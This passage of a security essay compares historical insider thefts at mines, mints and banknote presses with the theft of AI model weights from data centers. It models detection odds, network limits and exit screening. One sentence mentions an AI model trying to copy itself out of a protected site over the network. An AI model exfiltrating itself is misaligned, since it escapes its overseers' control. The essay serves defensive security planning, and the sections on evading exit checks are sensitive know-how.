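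The network limit makes this more pressing because, under the draft, any larger transfer goes out on encrypted storage media, so some drives will leave the protected area legitimately. A screener who finds one needs a quick way to tell whether it is an approved transfer, such as a sealed case with a serial number that two other people have already authorized. Otherwise the screener has to rely on the carrier's word.

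## What the cases imply for a compute hall

The SL5 draft leaves operators to write their own exit rules. They have no public case of stolen model weights to learn from, so they have to reason from thefts of other things. The table compares six cases. The row on the Dewas official describes an allegation, because no trial of him is publicly known.

| Site | Item stolen | Exit check | Who stole | Number of trips | What exposed the theft | Could reconciliation have shown it? |
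|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argyle mine, from about 1988 | Rough diamonds | Not described for security staff | Security officer, with accomplices outside | Unknown, over about a year by his own account | Stones on the market, then his wife's confession | No, the mine had not yet registered the stones |
| Debden, about 1988–92 | Worn banknotes | Random searches | Plant staff, including a group leader | Unknown, though one thief described nine or ten thefts | £100,000 in cash paid to an insurer | No, the last count had already taken place |
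| Philadelphia Mint, 2007–09 | Error coins | Unknown, evidently weak | Mint police officer | Unknown, about 320 at 100 coins a trip | Not made public | Only by weighing rejects again before crushing |
| Royal Canadian Mint, 2014–15 | Gold samples | Archway detector, then wand | Refinery operator | Up to 22 | A bank employee's question | Yes, if staff had counted the samples |
| Coeur d'Alene casino, 2016 | Cash | Not described | Count-room employee | Unknown, over about 15 weeks | Not made public | Yes for slot-machine cash, hardly for table cash |
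| Dewas press, to 2018 | New and rejected banknotes | Search that left out officers' shoes | Senior official in note inspection | Unknown, 64 to 160 at two bundles a trip | Guards who saw odd movements | Yes, if someone had counted rejects until destruction |

The account of the exit check at Dewas comes from a guard-force official quoted in Business Standard. He said that the man was in the officer category and that, under the procedure, guards could not remove his clothes or shoes when he left the high-security zone. Guards later found two bundles of notes in those shoes. The exit check therefore seems to have missed him because of his rank, not because it skipped everyone's shoes.

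In the published accounts, no routine exit check exposed any of these six thefts. The cases are good evidence of how exit checks fail but not of how often, because long thefts are the ones that lead to trials, films and royal commissions. A worker whom a screener stops on the first attempt may get a short hearing in a magistrates' court, as some of Debswana's employees did, and almost nobody writes about it.

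At five of the six sites, the thief took something that the employer had not yet recorded individually or had stopped recording. The public account of the sixth case, the casino theft, doesn't say whether the cash had been counted. The cases differ more in how they ended. Money led to the discovery of the thieves in Ottawa and Debden, a quarrel ended the Argyle thefts, and guards caught the official at Dewas by watching him.

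### Copying leaves no shortage

Unlike a diamond thief, a technician who copies model weights leaves the originals in place, so an inventory of the hall's drives will not reveal the theft. Reconciliation can still work, but it has to cover the devices that could carry a copy and the logs that would record the copying.

For devices, the site compares what came in with what went out, as the British register of authorized equipment would allow. Logs are harder. Let R be the amount of data that machines read from the weight store in a day, and J the amount that approved jobs should have read. The unexplained amount is

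U = R − J

If 1,000 servers each load a 1-terabyte model once a day, the daily total is 1,000 terabytes, and one stolen copy adds 0.1%. Restarts and failed jobs could easily make the total vary by more than that, so the copy could go unnoticed. Errors in the Ottawa mint's gold accounts could hide a theft in the same way.

Counting loads works better than counting bytes. If the system records the machine, the job and the approver for each load of the model, one extra load stands out as an unexplained item, even among many ordinary loads. The gold discs that the Mint's staff found missing in 2018 were easier to track because they too could be counted one by one. The people the log covers must also have no access to it, as with a casino's meter readings.

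Copying also makes a theft harder to undo after an arrest. A court could order Lawrence to repay the Mint, and the Bank of England eventually recovered most of its stolen money, but a developer that gets a stolen drive back cannot know whether someone copied it first. Finding out about the theft is still useful, because the developer can warn others and fix the weakness that allowed it.

### One trip instead of 22

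Lawrence needed up to 22 trips. If the Mint's exit check had caught one attempt in ten (d = 0.1), he would have had about a 10% chance of getting all his gold out in 22 trips, since 0.9^22 is about 0.098. The same check would do little against someone who carries out a full set of weights in one trip, because that person would have a 90% chance of getting past it.

To hold a thief who makes only one trip to the same 10% chance of success, the site needs d = 0.9. Even if it screens everyone, the detector and the secondary search must each work about 95% of the time, because 0.95 × 0.95 is roughly 0.9. Few employers seem likely to reach that level, and none of the cloud companies has published a figure that would show it.

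The weaker check also deters less. Someone who expects a payment P if he succeeds, and who values the harm of being caught at S, comes out ahead if

(1 − d)P > dS

which means that the payment must exceed S × d/(1 − d). At d = 0.1 a bribe of one-ninth of S is enough, and at d = 0.9 it takes nine times S. For a technician who puts the cost of prison and a ruined career at $2 million, the minimum bribe goes from about $220,000 to $18 million. A government could pay either sum, and could threaten him instead, but a larger payment is harder to arrange and harder to hide. The calculation treats the thief as a careful gambler, which Lawrence, with his local dealer and his own name on the cheques, plainly wasn't.

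A theft that takes only one trip leaves no pattern in the alarm log. Lawrence set off the archway 28 times, so the log could have identified him within weeks. Someone who carries out a copy of the model weights sets it off once at most, so the screener has to resolve that alarm before letting the person leave.

Physical goods can also be stolen in large amounts at once. In the High Court of Justice's *The Bank of England and Gibson and others* (1994), Winwright said that one theft at Debden brought him and Longman £100,000 each. They could go back for more, and did, whereas a thief with a complete copy of a model has no need to return until there is a better model to take.

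### How small a model is

A trillion weights at one byte each take up 1 terabyte, which fits on one small device. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released a model of that size, Kimi K2, in 2025. Ten times as many weights would still fit on a few drives. By contrast, Lawrence's gold weighed nearly 5 kilograms and the Philadelphia coins at least 260 kilograms, so both men had to take the metal out in many loads.

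A thief who takes a model out in several loads needs all of them, because half of a model's weights will not run as the original model. Lawrence, by contrast, could have sold 11 pucks for half the price of 22. A site that can force a theft into ten trips therefore gains a lot from a modest check. If each trip has a 10% chance of detection (d = 0.1), the thief has about a 35% chance of completing all ten.

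Copying a large file also takes time, which gives the defender a chance to respond, and the operator can slow the copying further. A mine has no similar way to slow someone picking up a stone. At 1 gigabyte a second, 1 terabyte takes about 17 minutes to copy, which is long enough for an automatic alert but perhaps not for a person to respond. If the operator limits every local port to 10 megabytes a second, the same copy takes nearly 28 hours. That is longer than any shift, so the technician would have to leave a device running in the hall and come back for it.

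Some repairs need faster transfers than the limit allows, so staff would need a way to lift it. Each exception should require a second person's approval, because anyone who can lift the limit alone can remove the protection.

### A buyer who never has to sell

The thieves who took diamonds, gold and error coins had to sell them, and each sale brought in another person who might talk or ask questions. Lawrence needed a gold dealer and a bank. According to New Jersey 101.5's *North Wildwood Man Sentenced For $2-Million in Coin Thefts*, Gray's buyer specialized in imperfect currency, so Gray had few potential buyers. At Argyle, JCK reports, the mine's operator did not realize anything was missing until pink stones turned up in Antwerp and Geneva.

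A state that receives stolen weights can run the model on its own computers and never show it to anyone, so the developer may get no outside warning. If someone did recover the copy, the developer could compare it with its own file, byte for byte. Argyle lacked that advantage, since the Geneva gem dealer Theo Horowitz told JCK that nobody can prove where a diamond came from once it has left the mine.

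A state that steals weights need not sell them, but it may have to pay the person who carries them out, and he may spend the money as conspicuously as the Debden couples did. A financial review could find him if he did it for money, but it would miss someone who acted from loyalty or under threat. It would probably also come too late, because the state can use the weights as soon as it has them.

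A gang that wants to sell stolen model weights or rent out access to the model has to advertise to strangers, as a thief with stolen coins does, and one of those strangers may work for the police. Customers may therefore still expose ordinary criminals, as they exposed thieves in the older cases. An operator whose main worry is a foreign intelligence service should assume that nobody outside will alert it to a theft.

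### Routes that avoid the exit

Diamonds can leave a mine over a fence or in a vehicle, but they cannot leave by cable. Model weights can, and no exit check would see them go. A thief who knows the odds picks the easiest route, so what matters to the site is

d = min(d_exit, d_network, d_elsewhere)

where each term is the chance of catching a theft by that route. If the exit catches 90% of attempts and the network catches 20%, an informed thief uses the network and succeeds 80% of the time. The operator would then gain nothing against him by improving the exit.

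Thiergart and colleagues propose a physical limit on outgoing data that should hold even if other security measures fail. At 1 megabit a second, for example, 1 terabyte takes about 93 days to send, and at a tenth of that speed it takes more than two and a half years. A limit this tight makes it quicker to carry data out the door than to send it, and a very good exit check is worth its cost only when that is true.

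The "elsewhere" term may be the weakest. In a conference talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that researchers sometimes still kept model weights on their own hardware and laptops, though she expected companies to confine them increasingly to data centers. Searching people as they leave the compute hall doesn't protect a second copy stored in an office across town. She also mentioned an engineer who walked out of Google's front door with more than 500 documents on chip design. She was probably referring to a man whom US prosecutors charged in 2024 and accused of uploading files to a personal cloud account. If so, even daily searches at that door might have found nothing.

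Exit screening protects weights and hardware, but it is the wrong control for research ideas, which people can take out without a device. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes weights from the methods that improve AI systems, some of which a person can pass on in a brief conversation.

The SL5 draft also treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider. Such a model can't carry anything through a door, so it would presumably use the network, and the mines and mints offer no precedent for stopping that.

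### Advantages that mines and mints lack

The differences so far mostly favor the thief, but some favor the guards. Few people need to enter a compute hall. At the Royal Canadian Mint, about 1,000 people passed the archway each day, so a 2% rate of harmless alarms would have given guards 20 a day to resolve. At 15 minutes each, that is five hours of work. At the same rate, a hall that 30 people leave each day would have about 0.6 alarms a day, which would take nine minutes. The true rate might be several times higher because technicians carry tools, but even then the guards would have time to be thorough.

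Technicians also rarely need to handle storage that holds weights, since most of their work concerns power, cooling, cables and failed components. A refinery worker has to touch gold to do his job, but a compute hall's operator can bar most technicians from the racks that hold weights and require a reason for each visit.

Serial numbers and encryption help further. Let k be the chance that a thief inside the hall gets hold of a copy he can read. The chance that he succeeds by the door is then

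k × (1 − d)

With k = 1 and an excellent exit check (d = 0.9), he succeeds 10% of the time. If encryption and dual control cut k to 0.05, he succeeds 4.5% of the time with a poor check (d = 0.1) and 0.5% of the time with the excellent one. These values are invented, but they suggest spending first on encryption and dual control. Mines search bodies so intensively partly because diamonds, unlike data, can't be encrypted.

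The data is most vulnerable while it is readable. Thiergart and colleagues want weights to stay encrypted until they are inside the AI chip, but acknowledge that current commercial chips do not meet the draft's requirements. Until chips improve, a dishonest administrator who can reach a running system may still get a readable copy, and k may be higher than the operator thinks.

Unlike gold, a stolen model also loses value as developers release better ones. A thief delayed by a year may get a model no better than those open developers have already released. This is more reassuring to a company protecting its sales than to a government worried about what the model can do.

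The old cases apply almost unchanged to stolen hardware. A top AI chip can cost tens of thousands of dollars, several times the value of one of Lawrence's pucks. A stolen chip leaves a shortage and has to be sold, and a thief who wants to get rich has to come back for more. The hall is better placed than the refinery in one respect, because its operator can detect a chip or memory module missing from a running server within minutes. Spare parts on a shelf and failed parts awaiting return lack that protection, and they are the closest match for the pucks and the error coins. An operator might therefore justify an exit check by hardware theft alone, and the check would also give weights some protection.

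### Practices that transfer

Reviewing alarms across shifts, which the Ottawa mint failed to do, is the practice with the most direct precedent. A data center's screening system should record each alarm under the person's name and send repeated alarms to someone outside the guardroom. This would work well against a technician who steals memory modules every week, but it would do little against a single theft of a set of model weights.

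For that theft, the site needs the other remedy from Ottawa, a secondary search that can find whatever set off the archway. The Mint bought modern metal detectors after its own theft, according to CoinsWeekly's *Theft at the Royal Canadian Mint*. If those were only archways, they improved the part of the check that already worked. A data center can test its check by sending staff through with the smallest device that could hold its model and measuring how often the archway goes off and how often the follow-up search finds the device. It should repeat the test whenever storage devices get smaller.

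Many data centers could compare a person's screening readings on entry and exit, which the Mint apparently did not do. Microsoft, for example, screens people both entering and leaving the server floor. A metal hip gives much the same reading both times, while a drive taken from the hall raises the exit reading. The comparison misses a device that someone carries both in and out, so guards also have to resolve alarms at the entrance.

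The Dewas case shows why exit searches have to cover every rank. Under the SL5 draft, only staff with the highest clearance may enter the protected area without an escort, so a foreign intelligence service would most want to recruit them. Exempting them because the company has vetted them would repeat the press's mistake with the most dangerous group. Guards should also search visiting executives and the AI developer's senior researchers, who may expect to be waved through.

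Debden, Philadelphia and Dewas all lost items that were waiting to be destroyed. The equivalents in a compute hall are failed drives, retired chips and old checkpoints that nobody plans to use again. An operator that encrypts its drives can protect their data at once by destroying the key, much as a bank could have punched holes in worn notes at the last count. This works only if nobody has kept another copy. Retired chips can't be protected this way, so the operator should count them by serial number until they reach the shredder or the buyer.

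The Argyle and Philadelphia cases are reasons to check the screeners. Pairing screeners at random protects less against a single large theft than against repeated small ones, because the thief needs only one shift with a corrupt pair. A second check by a different employer, or a rule that an outsider must agree before anyone closes an alarm, would help more. Investigators should also come from outside the security department, since the police at Argyle confided in one of the thieves.

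Jwaneng's automated plant is the best precedent for removing the need for handling, although Debswana still wanted scanners there. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes something similar for sites that only run finished models. The proposal combines fixed software, restricted physical access and data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. RAND says proven technology is enough to build such sites today, but that the restrictions limit their general use. A company that trains new models every week could not easily work under those restrictions.

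Hardware will fail in a sealed hall, just as machines jam in a diamond recovery plant, but the operator can choose when to open the door for repairs. If a hall has 500 failures a year, repairing each one separately takes 500 visits. If staff leave failed machines off and repair them once a month, there are only 12 visits, few enough for the operator to have two people watch each one and check every part that comes out. The average failed machine would wait half a month, so about 21 would be idle at any time, or 0.2% of capacity in a hall of 10,000 machines.

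### Body X-rays for data center staff

A low-dose X-ray scanner would show whether a worker who sets off the archway has metal inside the body, which the Ottawa guards could not determine. The IAEA considers imaging people to detect theft always unjustified. An operator would therefore need a strong reason to propose such a scanner, and the reasons are weaker at a data center than at a diamond mine.

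A metal-detecting archway may detect a storage device, which contains metal, but it cannot detect a diamond. A data center can also check its devices and its log of model loads while the worker waits, whereas a diamond mine has no comparable records.

Radiation dose is a weak objection if the site scans people only after an unexplained alarm. Someone who leaves 200 times a year and sets off the archway on 2% of exits would have at most four scans a year. At 0.006 millisieverts per scan, they would receive up to 0.024 millisieverts, about 2% of the annual public limit. On the usual assumption that cancer risk is proportional to dose, this would add roughly one in 800,000 to their lifetime risk. Debswana's workers would have taken on many times that risk. The IAEA would still object to scanning people to detect theft, even at this low dose.

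Privacy protects employees but also makes theft harder to detect. CoinsWeekly reports that the Mint's press office cited employees' right to privacy at the daily inspection, a right that Lawrence exploited. An employer that cannot look inside the body will sometimes let a thief through. Still, a scan that shows the inside of the body is a serious demand to make of technicians, nearly all of whom are honest.

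A site can start with less intrusive steps. It can have the worker change into clothing without metal and walk through again, then compare the reading with the one from that morning. If the reading is still too high, staff can check whether any device is missing and whether the log shows a load that nobody approved. If they find either, the site has reason to call the police, who have powers that an employer lacks. The worker could still be carrying something even if both checks find nothing, but much less doubt would remain than the wand left in Ottawa.

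Routine X-rays of data center staff therefore look unjustified, and scans after an alarm look hard to justify. The best case for an exception would be a site that held model weights whose theft threatened national security, already limited its network tightly, and had seen other checks fail in tests. A government would have to decide whether to allow the exception, and it should first ask why anyone at the site still needs access to a readable copy of the weights.
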